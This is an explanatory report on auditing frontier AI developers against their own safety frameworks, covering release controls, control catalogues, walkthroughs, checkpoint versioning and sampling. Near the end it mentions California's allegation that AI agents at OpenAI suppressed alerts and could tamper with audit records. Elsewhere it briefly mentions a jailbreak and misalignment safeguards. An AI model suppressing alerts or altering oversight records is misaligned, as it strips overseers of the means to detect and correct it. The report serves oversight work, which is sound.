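On a plain reading, the Midas Project has the stronger argument, because the column stating what OpenAI must do has no such condition. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* likewise describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

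OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High capabilities in any tracked category. But if autonomy were always necessary, the separate line for cybersecurity would add little.

Even under OpenAI's interpretation of the rule, an auditor could not have tested it, because the framework sets no score or task length at which autonomy counts as long-range. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

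A definition fixed before the launch would have settled whether OpenAI complied. For example, the framework could have required an approved report on misalignment safeguards before more than 100 employees used any model rated High for cybersecurity. The auditor would then compare the date of the rating, the number of internal users and the date of the approval. If OpenAI wanted the autonomy condition, it could have limited the rule to models that completed at least half of a named set of eight-hour tasks, and the auditor would also need the model's score. These numbers are invented, and critics might well call either rule too weak, but that would be a dispute about the framework's adequacy rather than OpenAI's compliance.

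An auditor should apply the definition in force when the control should have operated. The Midas Project took a similar view of OpenAI, arguing that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before releasing the model. A clarification can apply from the day the company publishes it, but not to earlier events; otherwise a company could remove a deviation by explaining what it had meant.

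The legal question was still open when Nolan reported the dispute. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

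### The box-ticking objection

Many people who write safety policies resist precise wording because they expect staff to do whatever the auditor counts and neglect the rest. Anthropic's experience is some evidence for this. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that the latest round had finished three days late, and that the extra time had produced better evaluations. It concluded that the short interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and extended it to six months.

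A team that rushed its evaluation but met the deadline would have shown no deviation. Checking dates also would not have revealed a finding from the same review, that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts.

But because the policy contained a date, Anthropic could identify the shortfall, publish it and defend a change. If it had promised only to evaluate models regularly, it would have had no shortfall to report. Homewood and colleagues attribute the risk of box-ticking to vague commitments, since almost any behaviour can satisfy them.

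The objection holds for controls that record only that something happened on time. A developer can meet much of it by adding requirements on content, for example that each evaluation report list the techniques used and the known gaps. It can also specify who decides, based on which documents and by when, and leave the reasoning to those people. Anthropic now avoids prescribing lists of safeguards for future models because it finds them too rigid, and prefers to ask what argument for safety a developer should be able to make. A control can still require a named person to approve that argument by a deadline.

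Another drawback of precise promises is that companies may weaken them when they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker over time without clear justification. They warn that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell unjustified weakening from sensible adaptation. An auditor can help by testing each version of a framework for the months it was in force and listing the changes in the report.

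### The example developer's five controls

The example developer, an invented company, promises in its framework to evaluate every model, obtain safety approval before release and act quickly if a model proves dangerous. None of this can be tested until somebody defines "release" and "quickly". The company has converted the promise into five controls.

| Control | Owner | Timing | Evidence | Deviation |
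|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation report before sign-off | Head of evaluations | Before the safety committee decides | Dated report with the model version, the techniques used and the known gaps | Sign-off with no report, a later report or a report on another version |
| 2. Sign-off before first access | Safety committee | Before anyone beyond the training team uses the version | Recorded approval and server logs | Access before approval or without it, unless a valid waiver applies |
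| 3. Automated gate | Release engineering team | At every attempt to move a version to the next stage | Gate log, settings and record of changes | A version passes without the required entries, or somebody switches the gate off |
| 4. Waivers approved by a named officer and reported to the board | The named officer | Approval before access; report at the next board meeting | Signed waiver with reasons, and board papers | Wrong signatory, late signature or no report to the board |
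| 5. Threshold crossings escalated and deployment halted | Head of evaluations escalates; the named officer halts | Both within 48 hours of the test result | Time of the result, the warning, the halt order and server logs | Late or missing warning, or access that continues after the deadline |

Control 2 covers internal deployments as well as customer launches. If a sign-off is late, the auditor looks for a waiver, and if there is none, the late sign-off is a deviation from control 2. A waiver with the wrong signature, or one the board was never told about, is a deviation from control 4.

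The 48 hours in control 5 start at the test result, not when managers agree that the model has crossed a threshold, so managers cannot gain time by prolonging the discussion. The company has accepted in writing that this will occasionally cause a halt over a result that turns out to be wrong.

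## Control objectives from COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001

The example developer's five controls cover the main steps of a release but leave several supporting matters open. The head of evaluations could report on a biological test without knowing any biology. The release engineers could delete the gate's logs after 90 days, leaving an auditor no logs to test for most of the year. One engineer could both edit the model registry and enter approvals in it. Published safety frameworks usually don't address these matters either.

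Auditors fill such gaps with control objectives from published catalogues, which leave the company to choose the controls. For the logs, the objective would be a complete record of the audit period. The example developer might set its log system to block the deletion of logs for two years, and the auditor could check the setting and ask for the log from the first week of the period. Agreeing on a catalogue in advance also settles what counts as good practice, which the Illinois act leaves open.

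### Principles from COSO and IT practices from COBIT

The most general catalogue is COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013, first published in 1992). COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body sponsored by five American associations of accountants, finance executives and internal auditors. The framework treats internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance about operations, reporting and compliance objectives. Compliance means obeying laws and regulations, so a voluntary safety promise would probably fall under operations.

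The COSO framework has 17 principles in five components: control environment (five principles), risk assessment (four), control activities (three), information and communication (three) and monitoring (two). It does not list controls. Three of the principles are closely relevant to reviewing a model before release. Under principle 4, the organisation attracts, develops and keeps competent people. Under principle 9, it assesses changes that could significantly affect its controls, which could include a much more capable model. Under principle 13, it uses relevant, good-quality information, which for a safety committee means the evaluation report.

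COSO considers a system of internal control effective only if each component and relevant principle is "present and functioning". "Present" is close to design effectiveness and "functioning" to operating effectiveness. The components must also work together, and a major deficiency in any of them means the system cannot be judged effective. For example, a year of punctual sign-offs by a safety committee would not make up for having no member who could understand a cybersecurity evaluation. COSO also accepts that an effective system can fail through poor judgement, collusion or management override.

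COBIT 2019 is more specific than COSO and covers the management of information and technology. It comes from ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and governance specialists. Its 40 objectives fall into five domains. One domain has five objectives for the board, and the other four have 35 for management. Each objective comes with practices and activities, and a company can rate how well it performs them on a scale from 0 to 5. COBIT is voluntary, and ISACA expects companies to choose the objectives that suit their size and risks.

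Objective BAI07, on accepting changes, is the closest to a release process. Staff plan acceptance tests, run them in a suitable environment and then promote the system to production. BAI06 covers authorising changes, and APO07 covers staff skills, which would fill the gap about the head of evaluations.

BAI06 lets staff authorise emergency changes after making them, which is sensible when a payments server has crashed. If a developer applied the same rule to new models, a team could call a release an emergency and get the safety approval afterwards. The example developer should therefore exclude new models from its emergency procedure.

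### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation directs its work on AI. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the compulsory requirements, which include assessing AI risks and the effects of the organisation's AI systems on people, employing competent staff, controlling records, conducting internal audits and correcting failures.

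Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups. An organisation chooses the controls its risks call for, compares them with the annex, and justifies what it has included or left out in a document called the statement of applicability. Three entries matter most for a release:

- A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation. The organisation documents how it tests a system and the criteria for using those tests.
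- A.6.2.5 covers deployment. The organisation documents a deployment plan and makes sure that the system meets appropriate requirements beforehand.
- A.3.3 covers the reporting of concerns. Staff need a process for raising worries about the organisation's part in an AI system.

The organisation decides which requirements are "appropriate" under control A.6.2.5 of ISO/IEC 42001. A developer that requires a safety sign-off only for customer launches could conform even if its own staff use unreviewed models.

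A certification audit has two stages. The auditors first review the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They then visit, interview staff and inspect a sample of records to see whether the management system works as described. Shorter surveillance visits normally follow each year, with a full recertification after three years. Because the audit examines practice as well as documents, a developer with no working release process should have trouble passing.

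The certificate nevertheless covers only the management system within a stated scope, which may exclude the research division where new models first run. It is not an opinion on any particular release. The auditors also see only some of the records. If they inspected a random six of the example developer's 52 logged releases, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing all four late sign-offs.

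If the auditors found a late sign-off, they would record a nonconformity, and the company would look for the cause and propose a correction. The auditors could still recommend certification if the fault was minor and the plan was sound. This makes sense for a standard meant to encourage improvement, but a customer could not tell from the certificate whether a safety committee reviewed the model released in March.

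Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, which cover the controls of service providers, strengthen confidence in separate technical claims. They found little evidence that outside assurance extends to a developer's governance or to its compliance with its own safety framework.

The certificate can still help an auditor plan. The statement of applicability shows which controls the company claims to operate, and the certification auditors' report may list weaknesses worth following up.

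### Test steps for model providers

An auditor who has chosen an objective still needs a way to test it. The AI Controls Matrix comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), it has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including one on model security, and a questionnaire of 320 questions. Bregkou finds that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the objectives, partly covers 97 and misses five. The comparison gives little indication of how important each objective is, so a developer should not read it as a safety score.

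The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (22 June 2026) gives the test steps. For objective CCC-02, on quality testing, the auditor interviews staff, then collects the full population of releases from model registries, training databases, deployment logs and published model cards, and checks it against the change management records. The sample should include major and minor releases, fine-tuned variants and emergency releases. For each one, the auditor looks for test results, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and approvals from the research, product, governance, security, legal and safety teams.

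This is much closer to a usable audit programme than anything in COSO. The instruction to include emergency releases is especially useful because they are the most likely to have skipped a step. But the steps in CCC-02 do not explicitly include comparing the time of approval with the time of first access. All four of the example developer's late releases have an approval on file, so an auditor who followed the steps too literally could pass them. However, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt the procedures.

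Three other entries give useful steps. Under CCC-04, the auditor examines who can change a model and tests whether unauthorised people can start retraining it. Under CCC-07, the auditor introduces artificial faults to see whether monitoring detects them and alerts the right team. Under A&A-02, which covers independent assessments, the auditor obtains any ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 report and confirms that its scope included training environments and deployment systems, which is the most important check to make on a certificate.

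### COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI

COSO has also applied its principles to AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), which came out on 23 February, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. It suggests risks, controls and measures for eight uses of generative AI, such as extracting data or producing forecasts. KPMG (2026) distinguishes this kind of supporting guidance from COSO's frameworks, which set authoritative expectations.

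The guidance is mainly for companies that use AI in their own operations. In one example, a legal department uses a tool to find clauses in contracts, and in another, software matches invoices to purchase orders. None of the worked examples concerns a developer deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

Some of COSO's advice still applies to AI safety processes. COSO recommends treating models, prompts and settings as controlled items with a version history, and separating the people who configure a system from those who approve its output. Its example of an expense-monitoring model includes something close to a release control. Staff test a retrained version side by side with the old one before it goes live, and both the control owner and the reviewers sign off.

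According to the guidance, a company relies on AI for a control over its financial reporting if managers use an AI system's output as part of the evidence that the control works, for instance by approving entries after seeing only the AI's matches. The same reliance would occur in the example developer's safety evaluations if an AI system graded the test answers and the committee saw only the grades. The auditor would then need the grading model's version, prompt and settings, and would want to know how staff checked a sample of its grades.

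COSO also suggests that companies may have to redefine "control failure" by setting acceptable ranges for accuracy, bias and other measures instead of a single pass or fail. A range might suit a filter that blocks dangerous requests, since no filter catches everything. Extending the idea to sign-offs would be a mistake, because an approval either came before first access or did not.

By May, COSO had also issued documents on corporate governance and enterprise risk management, according to RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026). The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), one of COSO's sponsors, updated its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* in 2024. In March 2026, its magazine introduced the COSO guidance to members in Lamb's *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*.

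### Mapping the example developer's controls

An auditor might match the five controls to the catalogues as follows. The matches require judgement, and the last column shows what the developer must still supply.

| Control | COSO principle | COBIT 2019 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Controls Matrix | Missing from the matched entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation report before sign-off | 7 (risk analysis), 13 (quality information) | BAI07 (acceptance tests) | A.6.2.4 (verification and validation) | CCC-02 (quality testing) | Which dangerous abilities to test for, and how hard to look |
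| 2. Sign-off before first access | 3 (authority), 10 (control activities) | BAI06 (authorisation), BAI07 (promotion to production) | A.6.2.5 (deployment) | CCC-02 (release approvals) | Capability thresholds, and a rule that staff access counts as release |
| 3. Automated gate | 11 (controls over technology) | BAI06 (change control) | A.6.2.5, indirectly | AIS-06 (secure deployment) | The safety conditions that the gate enforces |
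| 4. Waivers approved by a named officer and reported to the board | 2 (board oversight), 12 (policies and procedures) | BAI06 (emergency changes), EDM03 (board oversight of risk) | A.3.2 (roles), clause 9.3 (management review) | CCC-04 (emergency approvals) | The grounds on which anyone may waive a safety review |
| 5. Threshold crossings escalated and deployment halted | 14 (internal communication), 17 (reporting deficiencies) | DSS02 (incidents) | A.3.3 (reporting of concerns) | CCC-07 (detecting deviations) | The threshold, and the 48-hour deadline |

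The catalogues are most useful for access, records and approvals, and offer much less on what a model can do. Similarly, Gomez and colleagues divide internal audits of AI developers into audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. They think ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to the systems, while audits of models need scarce specialists.

Capability thresholds are the clearest omission. An auditor can use A.6.2.4 to ask whether the developer set test criteria, but the standard does not specify how much help with a biological weapon would be too much. Another omission is elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. An evaluator who tried one prompt could produce the red-teaming record that CCC-02 calls for, as could one who spent three weeks building tools for the model.

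Whether the catalogues cover internal deployment depends on how the developer defines a release. The example developer counts its own staff's access as a release, so BAI07 and A.6.2.5 apply from the first internal user. For a developer that counts only customers' access, neither entry would apply until launch. Annex A also has controls on the responsible use of AI systems, but they mainly concern how people use a system once they have access to it.

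The Cloud Security Alliance is trying to fill part of the gap through its affiliate, the CSAI Foundation, which announced in April 2026 an annex to the matrix on catastrophic risks, including loss of human oversight and uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems. The announcement contained no control text, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance plans to develop validation methods by the end of 2026, run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and finish the work in December 2027, just before the Illinois audit duty begins. Until then, the thresholds and testing requirements have to come from each developer's own framework.

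## Walking one model release through the process and judging the design

The example developer now has five controls on paper. Before drawing any samples, the auditor should follow one release from start to finish, because written controls often don't cover a release route that every engineer knows about.

### Following one release

During a walkthrough, the PCAOB expects auditors to use the same documents and computer systems as the staff. A safety auditor follows a model release the way a financial auditor follows a transaction, from the moment the training team saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model at one point in its training) to the monitoring of the people who use the model. Along the way, the auditor looks for points where an unreviewed model could get through and for the controls the company has put there to stop it. The PCAOB says auditors should do this work themselves or supervise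 whoever does, because it takes so much judgement.

The auditor should choose the release, preferably an ordinary one, since the year's most publicised launch probably received unusual care. Using the same systems as staff means sitting beside the release engineer and looking at the live model registry, because a slide would only show what somebody believes the registry contains. The middle option that Homewood and colleagues suggest for compliance reviews would not give enough access for this. It provides internal reports, system documentation and staff interviews, but no technical sources such as monitoring systems, so the walkthrough would have to stop before reaching the live systems.

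At the example developer, the auditor picks a customer release from May. The head of evaluations opens the raw results and the report, dated 12 May, which carry the same version identifier. The safety committee's minutes record its approval of that version on 14 May. The gate's log shows that the gate found both entries in the registry on 15 May and let the version through. The server logs show the first customer request on 18 May. An analyst explains how she dealt with a monitoring alert the following week. Nobody raised a warning about this model, so for the escalation step the auditor can only ask the analyst whom she would call.

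The auditor finds no problems with this release, then asks the release engineer whether a model can reach anyone without passing the gate. He says it can. The gate runs only when somebody moves a version to the public production servers, but staff use new models through an internal service that loads them straight from storage, and the partnerships team gives selected customers early access on a separate server.

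### Questions at each handover

The auditor found the gap by asking about releases in general. The PCAOB encourages questions that go beyond the single transaction because they reveal the other types of transaction a process handles. It also wants auditors to ask staff what they think the procedure requires. In a safety process, it helps to ask this on both sides of a handover. The evaluators may believe the committee reads their full report, while the committee's secretary has been circulating a two-page summary.

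Some questions are worth asking at nearly every step:

- Which model version did you test? The answer should be an identifier that the auditor can look up, since a product name can cover several versions.
- Who could have stopped this release, and when did that person last stop one? If the answer is never, the releases may all have been good, or the power may exist only on paper.
- What happens on a Friday night? A team may want to replace a faulty model while the committee's chair is on a plane. Somebody will decide, and the auditor needs to know who and on what authority.
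- What if the evaluation finishes late? Somebody should have the power to move the launch date, and the evaluators should know who it is.
- Is there any other way to get a model to a user?

The question about late evaluations comes from a real case. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* relayed a report that OpenAI had completed the tests in one week and that some safety staff felt pressured to meet a launch date set by management. An OpenAI representative quoted in the Sun Journal said the company's leaders had agreed to launch an earlier iteration, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming.

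The fallback was sensibly designed, because it let the safety team object to the new version without cancelling the launch. But the plan, as the representative described it, dealt with alarming results, and an unfinished test may not have produced any. A developer also needs a rule for unfinished tests, especially if time is short. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that testers sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4.

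Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company appoint a liaison to save both sides time. The liaison can arrange these conversations but should not sit in on them, since a release engineer may be less frank about a way around the release process in front of somebody from head office.

### Testing the design of one control

After the walkthrough, the auditor judges each control by asking the same six questions. The table applies them to the example developer's gate.

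| Question | The gate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What is the objective? | No version reaches anyone beyond the training team without an evaluation report and a sign-off | Clear |
| Which failure should it catch? | A version with either entry missing | Catches it on the public route only |
| Does it act in time? | It runs before the public servers load the version | Yes, on that route |
| Does the owner have the authority and competence? | Release engineers run it, and one of them can both edit the registry and enter approvals | Doubtful, pending tests of who can alter the gate and its data |
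| What information does it use? | The registry entries for the exact version | Sound if the entries are accurate |
| What follows when it finds a problem? | The version stays blocked and the committee gets a notice | Sound |

The questions also work for controls that people perform. Applying the timing question to control 4, on waivers, shows that the board can only detect a bad waiver afterwards, so preventing one depends entirely on the named officer.

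The gate fails on the second question. Control 2 also applies to internal deployments and early customers, but on those routes it depends on whoever is deploying the model remembering it. This is a design failure. Examining all 52 entries in the company's release log would not reveal it, because the log lists only versions that went through the gate. An auditor would need the serving records to count the models that bypassed it. The gap may also explain some of the four late sign-offs in the log, since staff can start using a version before anyone submits it to the gate.

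The obvious fix is to put the check on every server that answers requests from outside the training team. But evaluators need the model before the committee can approve it, so the company would also have to allow a separate route for testing, with its own conditions on isolation and monitoring. Otherwise, staff would soon find a way round the new check as well.

OpenAI has extended its checks to internal use. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), after the Hugging Face attack the company introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" and an initial period of restricted deployment before making Astra models more widely available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI also paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards. An auditor would want to see whether software enforces the block or whether it depends on employees remembering it.

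Early customer access raises a similar question. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners, and it continued testing during the preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for the wider launch, reports that the company determined the safeguards were sufficient for the models to be "generally available". An auditor following that release would ask what decision covered the preview, what evidence supported it, and who made it.

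### Why one release is enough for design

A single walkthrough can be enough to judge a design because every release on the same route is subject to the same rules. If the gate was designed to check for a sign-off in May, it was designed to do so in October too, unless somebody changed it. A company that rebuilt its process during the year, as OpenAI did in 2026, needs one walkthrough for the old process and another for the new one. A single walkthrough is also enough to show that a design is inadequate, for example because the internal service bypasses the gate.

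Operation, unlike design, concerns what happened on every occasion. Four of the example developer's 52 logged releases had late sign-offs, so an auditor who picked one release at random would have a 92 per cent chance of choosing one that was signed off on time.

The PCAOB accepts that a walkthrough might provide sufficient evidence of operation, depending on the risk, the procedures performed and the results. A walkthrough might be enough for the example developer's gate on the public route, since software applies the same rule every time if nobody has tampered with it. It is unlikely to be enough for the committee's sign-off, which depends on people's judgement and guards against serious harm.

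### When the approved model is not the one released

A second design failure is a gate that checks only a model's name. This matters because developers often keep training a model while evaluators are testing it. Suppose the example developer has such a gate, and its committee approves a tested checkpoint on 3 September. The training team then spends a week teaching the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, and releases the result under the same name on 11 September. The report, the sign-off and the gate log are all in order, but the extra training has changed which requests the model refuses, so it may now help with some dangerous requests that the tested checkpoint refused.

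To catch this, the auditor compares the identifiers in the raw test results, the report, the sign-off and the server logs, which outsiders usually cannot do. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had tested, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety documents. One rater scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence. The scores rely on public information, so the companies may have better records internally, which an auditor with access to the registry could check in an afternoon.

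Company statements offer some reassurance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 used the released versions, but has no such note for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 4. Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 uses general names such as "gpt-5-thinking" and does not match them to the dated versions that customers can call. OpenAI may well have tested the released version, but outsiders have to rely on its statement that it did.

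Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more specific. The company ran its evaluations on the final version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a cautious way to show that a model is below a threshold. However, an auditor who reran the test on the released model might get a lower score, and would need to know why before reporting a discrepancy.

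A model's name does not reliably identify its version. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to one model in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by month, and the company assessed the August version separately and gave it the same risk ratings. If an approval had named only "GPT-5.6 Sol", an auditor could not have determined from it which model was approved.

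None of these cases proves that a company released a checkpoint its reviewers had not approved. The closest to an admission came in 2025, when OpenAI responded to criticism of its shorter tests by defending its testing of "near final" models, City AM reported. Whether such testing is good enough depends on what changed in the models afterwards.

Developers can reasonably object that they cannot repeat weeks of testing after every small adjustment. Anthropic's policy used to allow for this explicitly. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that Claude Opus 4.1 did not need new evaluations because it fell below the policy's standard of "notably more capable", though the company ran some voluntarily. OpenAI's April 2025 framework went further, according to Fortune (2025), which reported criticism from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the framework no longer required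 safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose).

Ignoring small adjustments is not always safe. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) warns that when a developer repeats a fine-tuning recipe, whether the resulting model works can depend on the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. A committee's approval of a recipe therefore does not cover every model trained with it.

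The design therefore needs a written rule for which changes reopen the review. Abraham and Bucknall propose full re-evaluation if a model's abilities or refusals shift beyond a set limit, updated documentation if its behaviour drifts, and a logged disclosure if the developer changes a component such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. Under any rule, someone outside the team that wants to launch should run a few tests to check that a change is small.

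The rule also needs an identifier that changes whenever the model does, such as a content hash, which is a short code calculated from the model's files. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate already labels its deployments with content hashes. If the committee records the hash of the checkpoint it approves, the gate can calculate the hash of the files it is about to release and block them if the two differ.

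A hash of the model's files will not detect changes to the safeguards around them. While testing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's protections, that succeeded 10 per cent of the time. After the company added further protections, the same attack never succeeded. Removing those protections later would not change the hash, so the sign-off should also list the safeguards and their settings.

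## Listing every release and choosing how many to test

In the walkthrough at the invented example developer, the auditor found two routes by which a model can reach users without passing the gate. To find out how often that happened, the auditor needs the population, the complete list of releases in the audit period. However large the sample, the auditor can't select a release that is missing from that list.

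### What counts as a release

A release is the first time anyone outside the training team, including other staff and automated agents, gets access to a model version. Most disagreements will be about what counts as a version. If it means only a set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, a team could switch off a safety filter, or let a model work unsupervised for eight hours instead of ten minutes, without creating anything new to review. An auditor should therefore treat a version as the weights together with the safeguards around them and the limits on their use. New weights, fine-tuning, a loosened safeguard, or a raised limit on tools, computing power or running time would each create a new version.

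The definition of "deploy" in California's SB 53 is narrower than the audit definition. Under the act (full text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), to deploy a model is to make it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A preview for selected customers is a deployment if they use the model for their own work, but perhaps not if they are mainly testing it, and customers often do both.

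Like the Illinois law, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" but does not define "extensively". The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed the assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements.

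The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the audit definition. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission notes. In that chapter, "use" includes the company's own use, and "model" can include versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Signatories may use a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable.

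| Event | Audit definition | AGORA text of SB 53 | EU *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get new weights | Release | Public report by the time of deployment | Full risk assessment first |
| Customers get a fine-tuned version | Release | Public report if the version is "substantially modified" | New assessment first if the change undermines the earlier case for safety |
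| The developer loosens safeguards or raises limits for customers | Release | Same as for fine-tuning | Same as for fine-tuning |
| Staff or agents get access | Release | Review if the use is extensive, and periodic summaries to the state | Only if the risks are acceptable |

SB 53 and the EU code both leave the developer some discretion. Under SB 53, each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified". The EU code names further training, additional tools and more computing power per answer as changes that could require a new assessment, but each signatory judges whether they are material. The signatory must finish the new assessment before a deliberate change reaches the market, but it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report for a change that only staff will see.

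The developer can keep a second list of minor changes that need no approval, such as tightening a filter or correcting a typo in the system prompt. The auditor can check whether any of them should have been listed as releases.

Two other kinds of access need their own lists. One is the evaluators' testing route, which the auditor should include because the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The other is customers' first access to a version that staff already use. If staff use a version in March and customers receive it unchanged in May, that is one release under the audit definition, but OpenAI, for example, describes requiring a safety review before each step. An auditor testing that promise would need a list of when customers first got each version.

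### Comparing the log with independent records

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, warns auditors that they cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that would include the omitted items. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor starts from the shipping documents, because the warehouse records what it ships whether or not the accounts department records a sale.

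For a model, the closest equivalent to a shipping document is the serving record, which the servers write automatically when they load a version and answer requests. The example developer's release log lists only versions that passed through the gate, so the auditor compares it with the serving record in five steps.

1. Fix the period. The auditor takes every version whose first request from outside the training team falls within the 12 months, and also looks at a few weeks on either side. A version that staff began using on 30 December might have a log entry dated January.
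2. Extract the records. The auditor watches an engineer run the query and reads its filters, since a filter for "production" would drop the internal service. The result is 64 model versions.
3. Remove duplicates. Seven of the 64 turn out to be the same version running under a second name or in a second data centre. The auditor confirms this by comparing content hashes and settings, because calling a new version a duplicate would be an easy way to hide it. That leaves 57.
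4. Match in both directions. Starting from the serving records, the auditor finds 52 versions in the release log and 5 that are missing from it. Starting from the log, the auditor finds all 52 entries in the serving records, so the company has not logged any release that never took place.
5. Explain the difference. Four of the 5 are internal deployments and the other is early customer access, all through the two routes that the walkthrough found. None of the 5 has a sign-off.

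Leaving aside the two late sign-offs that waivers cover, adding the missing releases raises the deviation rate from about 4 per cent (2 of the 52 releases in the log) to about 12 per cent (7 of all 57 releases). An incomplete list is likely to make controls look better than they are at other companies too, because releases that bypass the log often bypass the review as well.

Serving records can also have gaps. A server might not send its logs to the central system, or somebody might have deleted a few months of records. The auditor should check the serving records against records that other people keep for other reasons.

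| Record | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills for computing time | Machines that were running but sent no logs | Which version was running |
| Register of stored weights | Copies of a model with no entry in the release log | Changes to safeguards or limits |
| Access permissions | When staff or agents were first able to use a version | Whether they used it |
| Customer contracts and invoices | Early access that the partnerships team arranged | Internal use and free previews |

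Some developers should already have an internal registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes one among its security measures, with alerts if somebody copies the weights to a device the company does not manage. Signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objective, so if there is no registry, the auditor should ask what the company uses instead.

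Financial auditors can often get records from outside the company, such as bank statements, but most of the records in the table come from the developer itself. The same few administrators may control several of them. California has alleged that AI agents at OpenAI suppressed alerts, so agents could also interfere with these records. The bill from an outside cloud provider is useful because neither the staff nor the agents can edit the provider's copy.

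Even a perfect match cannot prove that the list is complete, because a researcher who took a model home on a disk and ran it there might leave no trace in any of these records. The auditor's report should therefore name the records the auditor compared and the servers they cover.

### How much a clean sample proves

Auditors usually test controls by attribute sampling, in which each item in the sample either has a deviation or does not. Suppose that a proportion p of all releases have deviations. A release picked at random is then clean with probability 1 − p, and if the list is long, the chance that n releases picked at random are all clean is

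(1 − p)^n

If one release in ten had a deviation, the chance of finding none in a sample of 22 would be 0.9^22, or 0.098. An auditor who finds no deviations in 22 releases can therefore have 90 per cent confidence that the rate is under 10 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is under 5 per cent, the auditor needs 59 releases without a deviation, because 0.95^59 is 0.048 and 0.95^58 is 0.051.

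The confidence figure measures how hard the test is to pass. With a sample of 22, a control that fails one time in ten would pass the test slightly less than 10 per cent of the time. A pass does not show that 90 per cent of releases had a proper sign-off.

Before testing, the auditor chooses a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate that would still allow reliance on the control. The PCAOB suggests 5 per cent or less if the auditor is relying heavily on the sample, and 10 per cent or more if other tests also provide evidence. In its example, which uses a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and a sample of 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 per cent is acceptably low if there are no deviations, but unacceptably high if there are two or more.

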